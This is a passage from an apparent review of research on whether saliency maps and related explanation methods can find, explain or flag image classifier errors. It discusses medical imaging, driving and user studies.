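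| Dogs: sound network, against the tag alone | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Dogs: reliant against sound, no tag in the image | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

The maps highlight the tag for a network that relies on it, but also for one that doesn't. On the dog photographs, the difference between the two almost disappears, and the plain gradient scores higher for the network that doesn't rely on the tag. So if a map of a misclassified dog highlights a tag, the tag may have caused the error, or the map may highlight it only because it is a sharp, high-contrast object. Removing the tag and running the network again would show which. With the blurred background, all four methods performed poorly even when the researchers knew about the blur.

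Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the untagged images that the maps can't reveal an unknown cue. Their similarity scores don't fit this conclusion well. On their own scale, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, so for three of the four methods the two networks' maps of hands did look different. The conclusion still seems right, because an untagged image has no tag to highlight, and a user with only the faulty network has no sound one to compare it with. Someone investigating a particular error is in a better position, because the cue that caused it will often be in the image.

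*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, contrary to the general verdict, that some post hoc explanations may detect unknown cues. It proposes a measure for comparing quite different kinds of explanation.

The 2022 experiments also tested two kinds of post hoc explanation other than maps. TCAV measures how much a user-defined concept, such as "tag" or "stripe", affects the prediction of a class. It could detect reliance on the tag or the stripes, but only if the user thought to test for them. The other method ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction, and it likewise required the user to pick an image that contained the suspected cue.

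Finally, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale, and the researchers warned half of the groups about possible spurious cues. Without a warning, the median rating for a classifier that relied on a spurious cue was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, TCAV or the ranking. The explanations therefore made people more doubtful, but not enough for the median rating to indicate rejection. With a warning, the median fell to 2 for people using TCAV and stayed at 3 for those using SmoothGrad. TCAV names the cue, which apparently helped people act on their suspicion more than seeing its location with SmoothGrad did.

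### When the map marks the right anatomy

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested the assumption that networks which avoid a spurious cue also have saliency maps that highlight the right anatomy. People rely on this assumption when, for example, a map highlights a patient's shoulder in a diagnosis of an enlarged heart and they blame the shoulder for the network's errors.

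The first experiment used a toy dataset in which the network had to tell images with one cross from images with two. During training, a small box in one of the bottom corners always indicated the right answer by its position, but it switched corners for the test. An ordinary network relied on the box and got every test image wrong. Several training methods that discouraged the network from using anything but the crosses corrected this, and the maps shifted from the box to the crosses, just as people hope they will.

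The researchers then built two similar traps from real chest X-rays. In the first, 90% of the training patients with an enlarged heart came from one hospital dataset, while most of those in the test came from another. In the second, the task was to detect pneumonia, and the cue was the direction of the X-ray beam through the patient, front to back or back to front. A network that learned the hospital or the beam direction would make many errors in the test.

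The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a network scores a random sick patient higher than a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. It also gives the overlap between the brightest parts of the integrated-gradients map and the region that mattered, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. For the heart, the region was a large circle that left out the edges of the image. For pneumonia, it was a set of boxes around the affected parts of the lungs.

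| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Scramble pixels outside the region | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Penalise responses that change when the outside is scrambled | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Make scrambled and whole images indistinguishable inside the network | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
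| Penalise the gradient of the logit gap outside the region | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Penalise the gradient of the log probabilities outside the region | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

For pneumonia, ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.20, so the network usually ranked a healthy patient as more likely to have pneumonia than a patient who had it. The third method raised the AUC to 0.68, the best result, but its maps overlapped the affected areas least. Penalising the gradient of the logit gap gave one of the highest overlaps but an AUC no better than guessing. In the heart data, three of the methods improved both AUC and overlap, but across all the trained networks Viviano and colleagues found no reliable link between the two.

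They suggest that the cause of poor performance may not always have a location. The direction of the beam, for example, affects the whole image, so a network can look at the lungs and still use the wrong feature. The samples were small and the spurious cues were strong, and Viviano and colleagues want tests in other settings before anyone draws strong conclusions. The overlaps for pneumonia were also tiny for every method, so any correlation would be hard to detect. Even so, a map that falls on the lungs does little to rule out a spurious cue as the cause of the network's error, and a map that falls on the shoulder doesn't prove that a spurious cue caused it.

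### A limit in principle

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some methods have a more fundamental limitation, so the difficulty of the planted cues may not fully explain why the maps of the time failed. The theorem covers any method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's value depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

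The theorem concerns what happens when a feature changes a little. For the function from the first section, which rises to 1 and then stays flat, integrated gradients gave an input of 2 a value of 1. It gives the same value for a straight line that reaches 1 at an input of 2, and for a function that rises to 2 at an input of 1 and then falls steadily to 1 at an input of 2. If we increase the input slightly from 2, the first function does not change, the second rises and the third falls, but we cannot tell from the value of 1 which function we have.

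Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can always happen under two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside that range. Second, the set of possible models must include ones that combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line behaviour further away. Reasonably large neural networks meet the second condition.

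Now suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether a model responds to small changes in a feature. Let the sensitivity be the guaranteed chance of recognising a model that responds, and the specificity the guaranteed chance of recognising one that does not. "Guaranteed" means that the chance holds for every model in the set. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. So without further knowledge of the model, the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

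Suppose a classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf, and integrated gradients shows that the snow in the photograph contributed to the lead of "wolf" over "husky". This result describes how the lead changes along the path from a black image to the photograph. It doesn't guarantee that slightly darker snow would reduce the lead, or that the model responds to small changes in the snow. Subtracting one class's map from the other's doesn't help, because the theorem also applies to the difference between two logits.

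The result is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that any particular map is wrong. It also doesn't cover Grad-CAM, whose values need not add up in this way, and the plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and tried to predict from the maps which changes would affect the output most. On images, integrated gradients, SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as guessing. This is a hard test, because a single pixel rarely matters much and people read maps by region.

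*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result for much simpler functions, in which only one group of features is correlated. It proposes giving credit to groups of features instead of single ones. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of defining the question, then changing the input many times to see how the model responds.

### Finding the faulty part and repairing it

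We can test a claim about which part of a network caused an error in the same way, by changing that part and seeing whether the error goes away. *Where do Models go Wrong?* (Levin, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) looks for the responsible filters, the small pattern detectors that produce the feature maps.

They run a misclassified image through the network and compute the loss, which measures how far the answer is from the true label. The gradient of the loss with respect to each weight shows how strongly a small change to that weight would affect the error. For each filter $k$, they average the absolute gradients of its weights to get $\bar{s}_k$. Some filters have large gradients for almost every image, so they subtract the filter's average over a set of validation images, $\mu_k$, and divide by its standard deviation, $\sigma_k$:

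$$\hat{s}_k = \frac{\bar{s}_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

A high score means the filter matters unusually much to this error. The method needs the true label, so it can help explain a known error but not discover one.

To test the scores, Levin and colleagues switched off the highest-scoring filters for every ImageNet validation image that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Switching off 100 filters lowered the network's confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for random filters. Switching off about 30 filters corrected the most errors, 12%, which is clearly better than chance but leaves most of them in place. Confidence in the true class rose by less than two percentage points on average. Switching a filter off is a crude repair, since the network may need the same filter to recognise the true class.

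The researchers also tried a gentler repair, adjusting selected filters with one training step on a single misclassified image. Across the images they tried, changing only the 150 highest-scoring filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected as many errors as changing the whole network. This is weak evidence on its own, because the training step used the image's correct label. So they also took a separate set of images, not used in the training step, and checked the ten errors whose filter scores were most similar to the original image's. Adjusting the high-scoring filters corrected more of these errors than adjusting random ones, but still well under half on average.

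The errors grouped as similar often seemed related. When the network labelled a great Pyrenees "kuvasz", another large white dog, the neighbouring errors were confusions between the same two breeds. Several beagles and basset hounds that the network had mixed up were photographed from above or with their legs out of view, and leg length is a major difference between the breeds. The method probably produces some of this grouping by itself, because the gradient of the loss depends on both the true label and the network's answer, so the corrections are better evidence that the errors had a shared cause.

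Levin and colleagues can also make a saliency map of the pixels that raise the chosen filters' scores. In one photograph, a ResNet-50 had labelled a great white shark "killer whale", and the map marked a seal and a boat. Covering the seal, which seemed the most obvious cause, did not change the label, but covering all the most strongly marked areas corrected it. When the researchers pasted the seal and boat into 40 other shark photographs, the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them. The average rise was only 3.75%, so the seal and boat contributed to the error but were far from enough to cause it on their own. ImageNet's photographs of killer whales often include man-made structures that resemble the boat, which may explain the association.

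On the same photograph, Grad-CAM for "killer whale" put much less weight on the boat and the sky. Levin and colleagues found that Grad-CAM tended to mark the whole main object even when the background had contributed to the error. In a larger test, they covered the pixels that their own maps ranked highest outside the main object. On average, this raised the probability of the true class and lowered that of the wrong class, while covering random pixels outside the object had no significant effect.

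This is some of the best evidence that a post hoc method can find part of an error's cause, because it comes from changing the network and the image. But a list of 150 filters doesn't give a reason people can understand, and the map made from it again shows only locations in the image. Tuning the network to repair the error on one image also introduced new errors elsewhere.

### Explanations in words

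A phrase can name a feature that a map only locates. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, describe a method called FaithTrace that explains a classifier's prediction in this way. Two other AI models first propose 130 short phrases that might fit the predicted class and the image. FaithTrace then uses CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common space, to find the direction in which the classifier's internal features would have to move to match each phrase better. If $v_t$ is that direction for phrase $t$, scaled to length 1, and $\nabla z_c$ is the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to the features, the phrase's score is

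$$I_t = \nabla z_c \cdot v_t$$

A high score means that a small step towards the phrase raises the logit. The phrases with the highest scores become the explanation.

Yamauchi and colleagues tested this on 100 misclassified images for each of five classifiers. For a ResNet-50, FaithTrace's top three phrases scored 0.069 on average, compared with 0.035 for the best earlier method and −0.027 for random phrases from the list. Fewer than 1% of FaithTrace's phrases had a negative score, compared with 18% for the earlier method. In one example, the classifier labelled a jay "little blue heron". The earlier methods produced "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior", which fit almost any bird. FaithTrace produced "wetland habitat", and most of the training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands.

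The explanation is plausible and more specific than a bright area around the jay would be. But the scores are weak evidence for it, because FaithTrace chooses its phrases by the same quantity that the test measures, so it was almost certain to score best. A second test took larger steps in the same directions and measured the predicted class's lead over the next-highest class. FaithTrace scored best on that too, but both tests changed the classifier's internal features, not the photograph.

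The score has a further problem when used to explain individual errors. A ResNet's last layer is a weighted sum, so $\nabla z_c$ is the list of weights for the class and is the same for every image. The photograph affects the score only through the direction $v_t$. A phrase could therefore score well because the classifier associates it with herons in general, even if this photograph contains little of what the phrase describes. The score also leaves out the true class, so it does not show whether "wetland habitat" favoured "heron" over "jay".

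Yamauchi and colleagues point out that hiding pixels could not properly test such explanations, since "snake body" and "scaly texture" would cover nearly the same area. The jay case is easier to test. Someone could move the jay to a dry background and see whether the classifier still answers "little blue heron", then put other jays in a wetland.

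## Can a map show that a prediction is wrong?

People usually try to explain an error after someone has noticed it. But a hospital that runs a classifier on new X-rays doesn't know which answers are wrong, and would like a warning that works without the true label. Detecting an error and explaining it are different tasks, and a saliency map could do either without the other.

If a classifier's maps were compact when it was right and scattered when it was wrong, a program could detect errors by measuring the scatter, but the scatter would not show which feature caused them. In contrast, the difference map for the husky in the snow explains much of that error, but someone has to know that the animal is a husky to make the map.

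Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, rank concepts that people understand by how strongly an image activates them, and use the ranking to judge both whether the classifier has failed and why. This lowered the false positive rate by 3.7% on ImageNet and by 9% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. Those figures measure only how well the method detects errors, and it could detect them well while still giving the wrong reasons for them.

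A wrong prediction may not come with a misplaced saliency map, although people commonly assume it will. In the misclassified bark photographs, for example, the maps fell on the trunk, where they should. But a few photographs aren't enough to establish how often errors come with misplaced maps, or whether a misplaced map adds any information beyond the classifier's own confidence.

### A test at three hospitals

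Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 25,554 chest X-rays. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. Then they tested both models on X-rays of other NIH patients and of patients from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi, which they treated as one site. They counted each pair of an X-ray and a possible finding, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, as one decision, for a total of 303,768 decisions per model.

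A model "flags" a finding when its probability $p$ exceeds a threshold $t$ tuned on NIH data. The margin measures how far above or below the threshold it is:

$$m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

With a threshold of 0.3, a probability of 0.6 gives a margin of about 1.25. The further the margin is from zero, the more confident the decision. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the model and hospital, so there were plenty of errors to detect.

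To measure whether a map was in the right place, the researchers outlined the lungs and heart on each X-ray and drew a slightly larger region $R$ around them. Anatomical enrichment compares the share of the map's positive values inside $R$ with the share of the image that $R$ covers:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{u \in R} L(u) \,\big/\, \sum_{u \in \Omega} L(u)}{|R| \,/\, |\Omega|}$$

Here $L(u)$ is the map's value at pixel $u$, and $\Omega$ is the whole image. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 96% of the map's total, the enrichment is 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the image area matters because hospitals frame the chest differently.

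The table shows how well the margin and the enrichment of Grad-CAM maps separated correct flags from wrong ones. The measure is again the AUC, which here is the chance that a random correct flag scores higher than a random wrong one. The last column gives the change when the researchers added enrichment to a detector that already used confidence.

| Model and hospital | Wrong flags | AUC of margin | AUC of enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
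|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, NIH | 64% | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.0022 |
| Convolutional, Stanford | 47% | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.0087 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 57% | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.0233 |
| Transformer, NIH | 65% | 0.660 | 0.524 | +0.0002 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 49% | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.0048 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 63% | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.0017 |

At the training hospital, the convolutional network's enrichment was no better than chance. The margin was also unimpressive, but it beat enrichment in every row. The detector in the last column combined the margin with a check of how much the probability changed when the X-ray was mirrored. Adding enrichment to this detector made almost no difference or made it worse, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any of the hospitals.

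### Why the same rule failed in Hanoi

The worst result came from Hanoi, the one place where the convolutional network's enrichment was informative. Chapagai and colleagues had fitted their detector on half of the NIH test patients. Among those patients, after accounting for confidence, flags with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often, so the detector gave enrichment a small negative weight. In Hanoi, such flags were more often right. The negative weight therefore lowered the scores of flags that were more likely to be right, and the detector's AUC fell from 0.669 to 0.646.

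The reversal is smaller than it sounds, since enrichment alone was roughly at chance at the NIH, and much of it probably comes from the mix of findings. In Hanoi, the median enrichment was 1.94 for flags of an enlarged heart and 1.33 for flags of infiltration, a hazy shadow in the lung. Only 58 of the Hanoi X-rays showed an infiltration but the network flagged 195, so at least 137 of those flags were wrong. An enlarged heart was present in 309 X-rays and the network flagged 179, so far more of those flags could be right. Enrichment can therefore separate right flags from wrong ones by separating enlarged hearts from infiltrations, even if it can't tell a right infiltration flag from a wrong one.

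The results for single findings support this. For the convolutional network, the median AUC of enrichment within a finding was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. A radiologist looking at one flagged infiltration would learn very little from how well its map fits the chest.

LIME and SHAP showed the same change between the NIH and Hanoi in smaller samples, so Grad-CAM alone can't be the cause. Refitting the detector with labelled cases from Hanoi gave enrichment a positive weight, but the gain of 0.009 was too small to distinguish from zero.

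### Why wrong flags have plausible maps

According to Chapagai and colleagues, the results are weak because a confident false positive needs strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence lies in the chest, just as it does for a true positive. If a network mistakes the shadow of a rib for a nodule, the map will mark the shadow. For the convolutional network, the median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for correct and wrong flags alike, and fewer than 3% of flags scored below 1.

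For flagged findings, enrichment was almost uncorrelated with the margin, even though a class activation map only rearranges the evidence in the score. Enrichment therefore contained information that the margin did not, but it failed to help because this information had little to do with whether the flag was right.

Other errors came from the threshold. At Stanford, the convolutional network detected less than 1% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs), compared with 42% at the NIH. It still ranked patients with edema above patients without it fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83, but the NIH threshold was too high for Stanford. No region of the X-ray causes such an error, so a heatmap does not show that the threshold needs retuning.

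Missed findings are the main exception to the negative result. When the convolutional network missed a finding, its map was usually more concentrated on the chest than when it correctly reported nothing. In Hanoi this gave an AUC of 0.221, which is equivalent to 0.779 when the score is reversed. Chapagai and colleagues interpret these errors as near misses, in which strong evidence fell just short of the threshold. The margin also captures near misses, and did so better, with an AUC of 0.842.

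Enrichment still helped detect missed findings when the researchers refitted the detector locally. The AUC rose by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and by 0.024 for the convolutional network in Hanoi. These results are exploratory, and refitting requires labelled cases from each new hospital. Chapagai and colleagues would rather use those cases to retune thresholds and confidence scores, which seems sensible given the edema result.

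### How far the negative result reaches

The study tests only one way to summarize a map, and it is fairly lenient. The region $R$ contains nearly everything that radiologists had marked as abnormal, so a map that highlights the wrong lung still gets a high score. A radiologist might notice that mistake. But a stricter rule would reject many correct answers. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map lay outside the radiologists' outline for about 31% of the Stanford findings that the convolutional network flagged correctly, and for 85% of those that the transformer flagged correctly.

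The NIH labels are another weakness, because software extracted them from written reports. Some apparent false positives in the NIH data may be real findings that the labels missed, which would have convincing maps. This can't explain the whole result, because panels of radiologists labelled the X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. The researchers also did not test whether human readers could detect errors from the maps, although they cite a randomised study in which explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model.

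In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) used a more precise reference, the boxes radiologists had drawn around abnormalities in the Hanoi X-rays. They made 1,528 integrated-gradients maps for three networks. When a network named the wrong disease, its maps still concentrated on real abnormalities more than expected by chance. For one network, 51.4% of the missed findings were "attentive", meaning the map marked the abnormality even though the network failed to report it. Such a map might help a radiologist find the disease, but the area it highlights would not show that the network's answer was wrong.

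### When the map marks the lesion

A map can highlight a cancer while the classifier relies on something else. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) therefore tests separately whether the map highlights the lesion and whether the classifier relies on it. The study uses 1,345 mammogram images with a known cancer and applies Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion to three kinds of convolutional network.

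For position, Jaheen checks whether the map's brightest point lies within 5 mm of the lesion. For reliance, the test fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and records how far the classifier's cancer score falls. It then subtracts the average fall when regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast are filled in the same way. A result of zero means the lesion affected the score no more than ordinary tissue did.

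Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the lesion in 58% of images of non-dense breasts but only 44% of images of dense ones, where white tissue can hide a tumour. The classifiers also relied less on the lesion in dense breasts and were less accurate there. So when a map's brightest point misses a cancer in a dense breast, the map may still be accurate, because the classifier may be using other tissue. In 94% to 99% of images, replacing the pixels that a map ranked highest lowered the classifier's score more than replacing those it ranked lowest, so the maps were at least partly faithful.

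That is mildly encouraging for error detection, but where a map highlights also depends on the kind of lesion. The ratio of lesion to background saliency was about 3.5 times as high for solid masses as for calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks. Calcifications were also more common in dense breasts, and such differences explained at least half of most gaps between the two groups. A misplaced map may therefore be a sign of calcifications rather than of a wrong prediction.

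Jaheen reports group averages and does not test whether position or reliance predicts errors in individual images. The averages also don't show how often a map marked a lesion that the classifier barely used. Both tests need a radiologist's outline of the cancer, which a new patient's mammogram would not have.

### Agreement between methods

One could also make several maps and see whether they agree, instead of checking one map against anatomy. Chapagai and colleagues mention disagreement between methods as a possible signal but did not test it. The most favourable recent evidence comes from *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (Bitew, Almaw and colleagues, 2026). Its system finds parasites in images of blood smears, and six networks then vote on the species. The team made a Grad-CAM, a LIME and a SHAP map for each prediction.

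A map counted as supporting the prediction if the overlap between its brightest quarter and the box annotators had drawn around the parasite was at least half of the two regions' combined area. Accuracy rose with the number of supporting maps, from 73.8% with none to 81.0% with one, 84.4% with two and 89.5% with all three. Adding this number to the networks' confidence raised the AUC for detecting errors from 0.812 to 0.836 (95% confidence interval for the gain, 0.008 to 0.041). This gain was larger than any from enrichment for flagged findings on the chest X-rays.

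The count measures agreement with a box drawn by a human annotator, although Bitew and colleagues describe it as agreement among explanations. Three maps that all marked the same wrong spot would count as no support. A clinic could not compute the count for a new smear unless a person or another program had first drawn the box.

The rule also depends on the parasite's size. The bright area is always a quarter of the cropped image, so a box that covers less than an eighth of the crop, or more than half, can never overlap it enough. Some of the rule's apparent ability to flag wrong predictions may therefore come from size, since parasites that are unusually small or large in the crop may also be harder to classify.

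The four accuracies cover all 2,847 crops, including the 1,708 used to train the networks. In a separate analysis of 60 held-out test images, predictions with at least two supporting maps were 7.3 percentage points more accurate than the rest, the same gap as in the full set. The gaps for the two parasite species and their confidence intervals also matched to one decimal place. Such close agreement would be surprising in a sample a quarter of the size, so the result needs checking on other data, which Bitew and colleagues plan to do.

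*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement between maps is informative only if the methods use the same baseline and alter the input in the same way. Otherwise they measure different quantities, and there is no reason to expect them to agree. It cites a comparison in which methods that people treat as interchangeable often ranked features quite differently. Random error can also make maps disagree. Bitew and colleagues ran LIME with only 100 altered copies of each image, and they admit that some of the disagreement may come from unstable maps.

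This objection seems stronger against using disagreement to explain an error than against using it to detect one. If two unrelated measurements disagreed mainly when the classifier was wrong, their disagreement would help detect errors even if nobody understood it. Only a test on new errors can show whether it adds anything to the classifier's confidence.

### Alarms for self-driving cars

A program can also learn what a network's maps normally look like and flag those that differ. Researchers have tried this with networks that steer cars. These networks output a steering angle rather than a class, so their maps mark the pixels that affect the steering.

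In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) trained a second network to predict a steering network's error from that network's saliency map. In gentle turns, the second network caught 42% of the errors larger than five degrees, while a version trained on the camera images caught 18%. In the sharpest turns, both caught 68%. The paper does not give the number of false alarms, so these figures are hard to judge.

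*ThirdEye*, by Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), needs no examples of failures. It makes SmoothGrad maps during normal simulated driving and summarises them, for example by average brightness or by how much they change from one frame to the next. It sounds an alarm when a summary leaves its usual range. In one example, the map highlighted the edges of the lane during normal driving, but a few seconds before the car left the road, much of the highlighting had moved to the background, as the common assumption predicts. In simulations with more than 350 failures, the method predicted up to 98% of them, up to three seconds ahead.

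Two years later, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared this method with a more direct measure of uncertainty. They trained several copies of the steering network from different random starting points and measured how much their outputs differed. On average, five copies detected 94% of the failures, and 78% of their alarms in abnormal conditions were correct. The map-based method detected 88%, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. It was also about a hundred times slower, because it computed a map for every frame.

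The maps helped predict failures in these simulations, though disagreement between copies predicted them better. But many of these failures came from snow, darkness and other changes that affect the whole picture. A network may confuse two similar lung diseases on an ordinary X-ray, and its map may look ordinary too.

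## Do maps help people understand errors?

A program that measures how much of a map falls on the chest may miss things that a radiologist would notice. It is hard to check whether a map helps people understand an error when nobody knows the real cause. Many researchers therefore test whether people who have seen explanations can predict what the classifier will do, which is easier to score.

### Why researchers ask people to predict the model

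Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) explain the reasoning behind this test in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. People call a linear classifier interpretable because they can predict how it will label a new input. Someone who has learned a network's rules from explanations should likewise be able to predict its labels for new images. Asking people whether they like an explanation doesn't test this, because an explanation can be convincing and wrong.

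People can predict a classifier's answers well without understanding how it works. Anyone who knows what a fox looks like can predict most answers of an accurate fox classifier, so Colin and colleagues choose images that the classifier gets wrong about half the time. An explanation can also give away the answer. If every map for "kit fox" were blue and every map for "red fox" were red, people could predict perfectly from the color alone. Colin and colleagues address this by hiding the maps during the test.

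The test is less suited to individual errors. Two people who both predict that VGG-16 will label the octopus "eel" get the same score, even if one attributes the error to the long arms and the other to the sea floor. Someone may also understand an error afterwards without having been able to predict it.

### Guessing the wrong label

Shen and Huang studied errors directly by asking people to predict them. They showed 150 crowd workers photographs that an ImageNet classifier with 79% accuracy had mislabelled. The workers saw the correct label, were told that an algorithm had mislabelled the image, and tried to pick the algorithm's answer from five options. The other four were random ImageNet classes.

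Some workers also saw five maps on the same page: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad, and three from ExtremalPerturb, which searches for a small part of the image that is enough to keep the classifier's output stable. The ExtremalPerturb maps left 20%, 40% or 50% of the image visible and blacked out the rest.

In the first experiment, nine workers judged each of 200 images, half of which came with maps. Accuracy was 0.73 with maps and 0.81 without. However, the two halves contained different photographs, and most of the workers took part in both conditions. The second, stricter experiment used 200 new photographs and showed each one with maps to one group of workers and without maps to a separate group. Accuracy was 0.63 with maps and 0.73 without, compared with 0.20 for guessing.

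| Kind of error | First experiment, with maps | First experiment, without | Second experiment, with maps | Second experiment, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of an object | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Another object | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Similar appearance | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Learned correlation | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Wrong reference label | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
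| All | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

Maps significantly reduced participants' accuracy for errors of similar appearance and learned correlation in both experiments. The small gains for errors involving part of an object or another object were not significant. In the second experiment, 112 of the 200 photographs involved errors of similar appearance, and these accounted for nearly all of the overall drop in accuracy.

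The random options make this drop hard to interpret. Suppose the classifier labelled a Labrador "golden retriever", and the other options were "teapot", "volcano", "trombone" and "bus". A worker could find the answer by picking the option most like a Labrador, without understanding the classifier. This shortcut probably explains much of the 0.84 score without maps. The black masks covered much of the photograph, and may have lowered the score just by making the resemblance harder to see. Using five dog breeds as the options would have better tested whether maps explain the confusion.

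The drop for learned correlations is more troubling, because a map that marks the background should help in those cases. But this result is based on few photographs, only 18 in the second experiment. The masks may also have hidden context that the workers needed, such as the rest of the bathroom in the "shower curtain" example.

Shen and Huang acknowledge that showing several maps together may have reduced the effect of the best one. They also suggest that the methods may work poorly on the images the classifier gets wrong. Their result is good evidence that people do not automatically benefit from seeing maps of an error, but weaker evidence that maps mislead people about its cause.

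### Foxes, wolves and leaves

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 crowd workers for three tasks and showed each person at most one kind of map. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, and most groups also saw maps. They then predicted which of two classes the classifier would choose for seven new images, this time without maps. One group saw maps made without using the classifier, to check whether just having something extra to look at improved performance.

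Maps helped most when the classifier relied on the background to tell huskies from wolves. After the third round, people who had trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted 84.1% of the classifier's answers, compared with 62.9% for those who had trained without maps. Maps also helped people predict how a classifier would sort leaves into two plant families. The finer maps (plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients) worked best on this task, perhaps because they could mark veins and leaf edges.

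The third task used a ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. No method helped significantly. In the last round, the groups with maps scored between 54.1% and 62.6%, and the group without maps scored 58.8%. This task is the most direct test of whether maps help people learn the pattern behind a classifier's mistakes, and it does not use the random options that complicate Shen and Huang's result.

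Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps failed because they show where to look but not what to look for, such as which ear shape counts towards which fox. To test this, they used a program that approximates human judgements of similarity to compare the highlighted regions of the two classes. The more alike the regions looked, the less the maps helped. There were only three tasks, so other differences between them could also explain this pattern, but it fits the argument that location explains least when a classifier confuses similar classes.

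They also found that a map's score on the usual faithfulness test, which hides the pixels the map ranks highest, did not predict whether the map helped people. If anything, the relation was slightly negative, so a map that passes the test may still be of little use.

### Recognising the right class from its map

If a map explains why a photograph got one label rather than another, people should be able to tell the maps for those labels apart. In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) showed people a photograph of an animal with maps for the network's four highest-ranked classes and asked them to pick the map for the true class. The participants knew some machine learning but had no experience with explanation methods, and each survey received only about 20 to 25 responses.

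People picked the right map 43.9% of the time with Grad-CAM, 35.8% with a contrastive version of Excitation Backpropagation, and 31.7% with plain gradients. With integrated gradients they were right 22.2% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Subtracting the unprocessed maps would show the difference between two classes, but people evidently could not see it in the separate pictures.

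In a second survey, participants saw a misclassified photograph with one map for its true class and one for the predicted class. They rated how strongly they agreed that the maps justified the mistake, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The averages for the nine methods ranged from 3.11 for integrated gradients to 3.38 for GradientSHAP, all close to "neither agree nor disagree".

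FullGrad, which combines coarse and fine detail in one map, came second in this survey with 3.36. In the first survey, though, people picked the right FullGrad map only 23.7% of the time. The surveys used different questions and images, but the results suggest that people can find a map reasonably convincing even when they can't tell which class it belongs to.

### What a map of a missed horse leaves out

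Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues found a small benefit from saliency maps in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would detect a cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar examples and the network's answers to them. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps for the examples, but never for the photograph they were asked about.

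Participants who saw saliency maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045). Most of the correct answers came from photographs that the network got right. Across all participants, accuracy was 79.4% when the network correctly detected the animal, 46.9% when it reported an animal that was not there, and 36.7% when it missed one. Participants expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. Overestimating the network's accuracy could therefore explain much of their poor performance on its errors. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that they did not design the study to compare these kinds of outcome.

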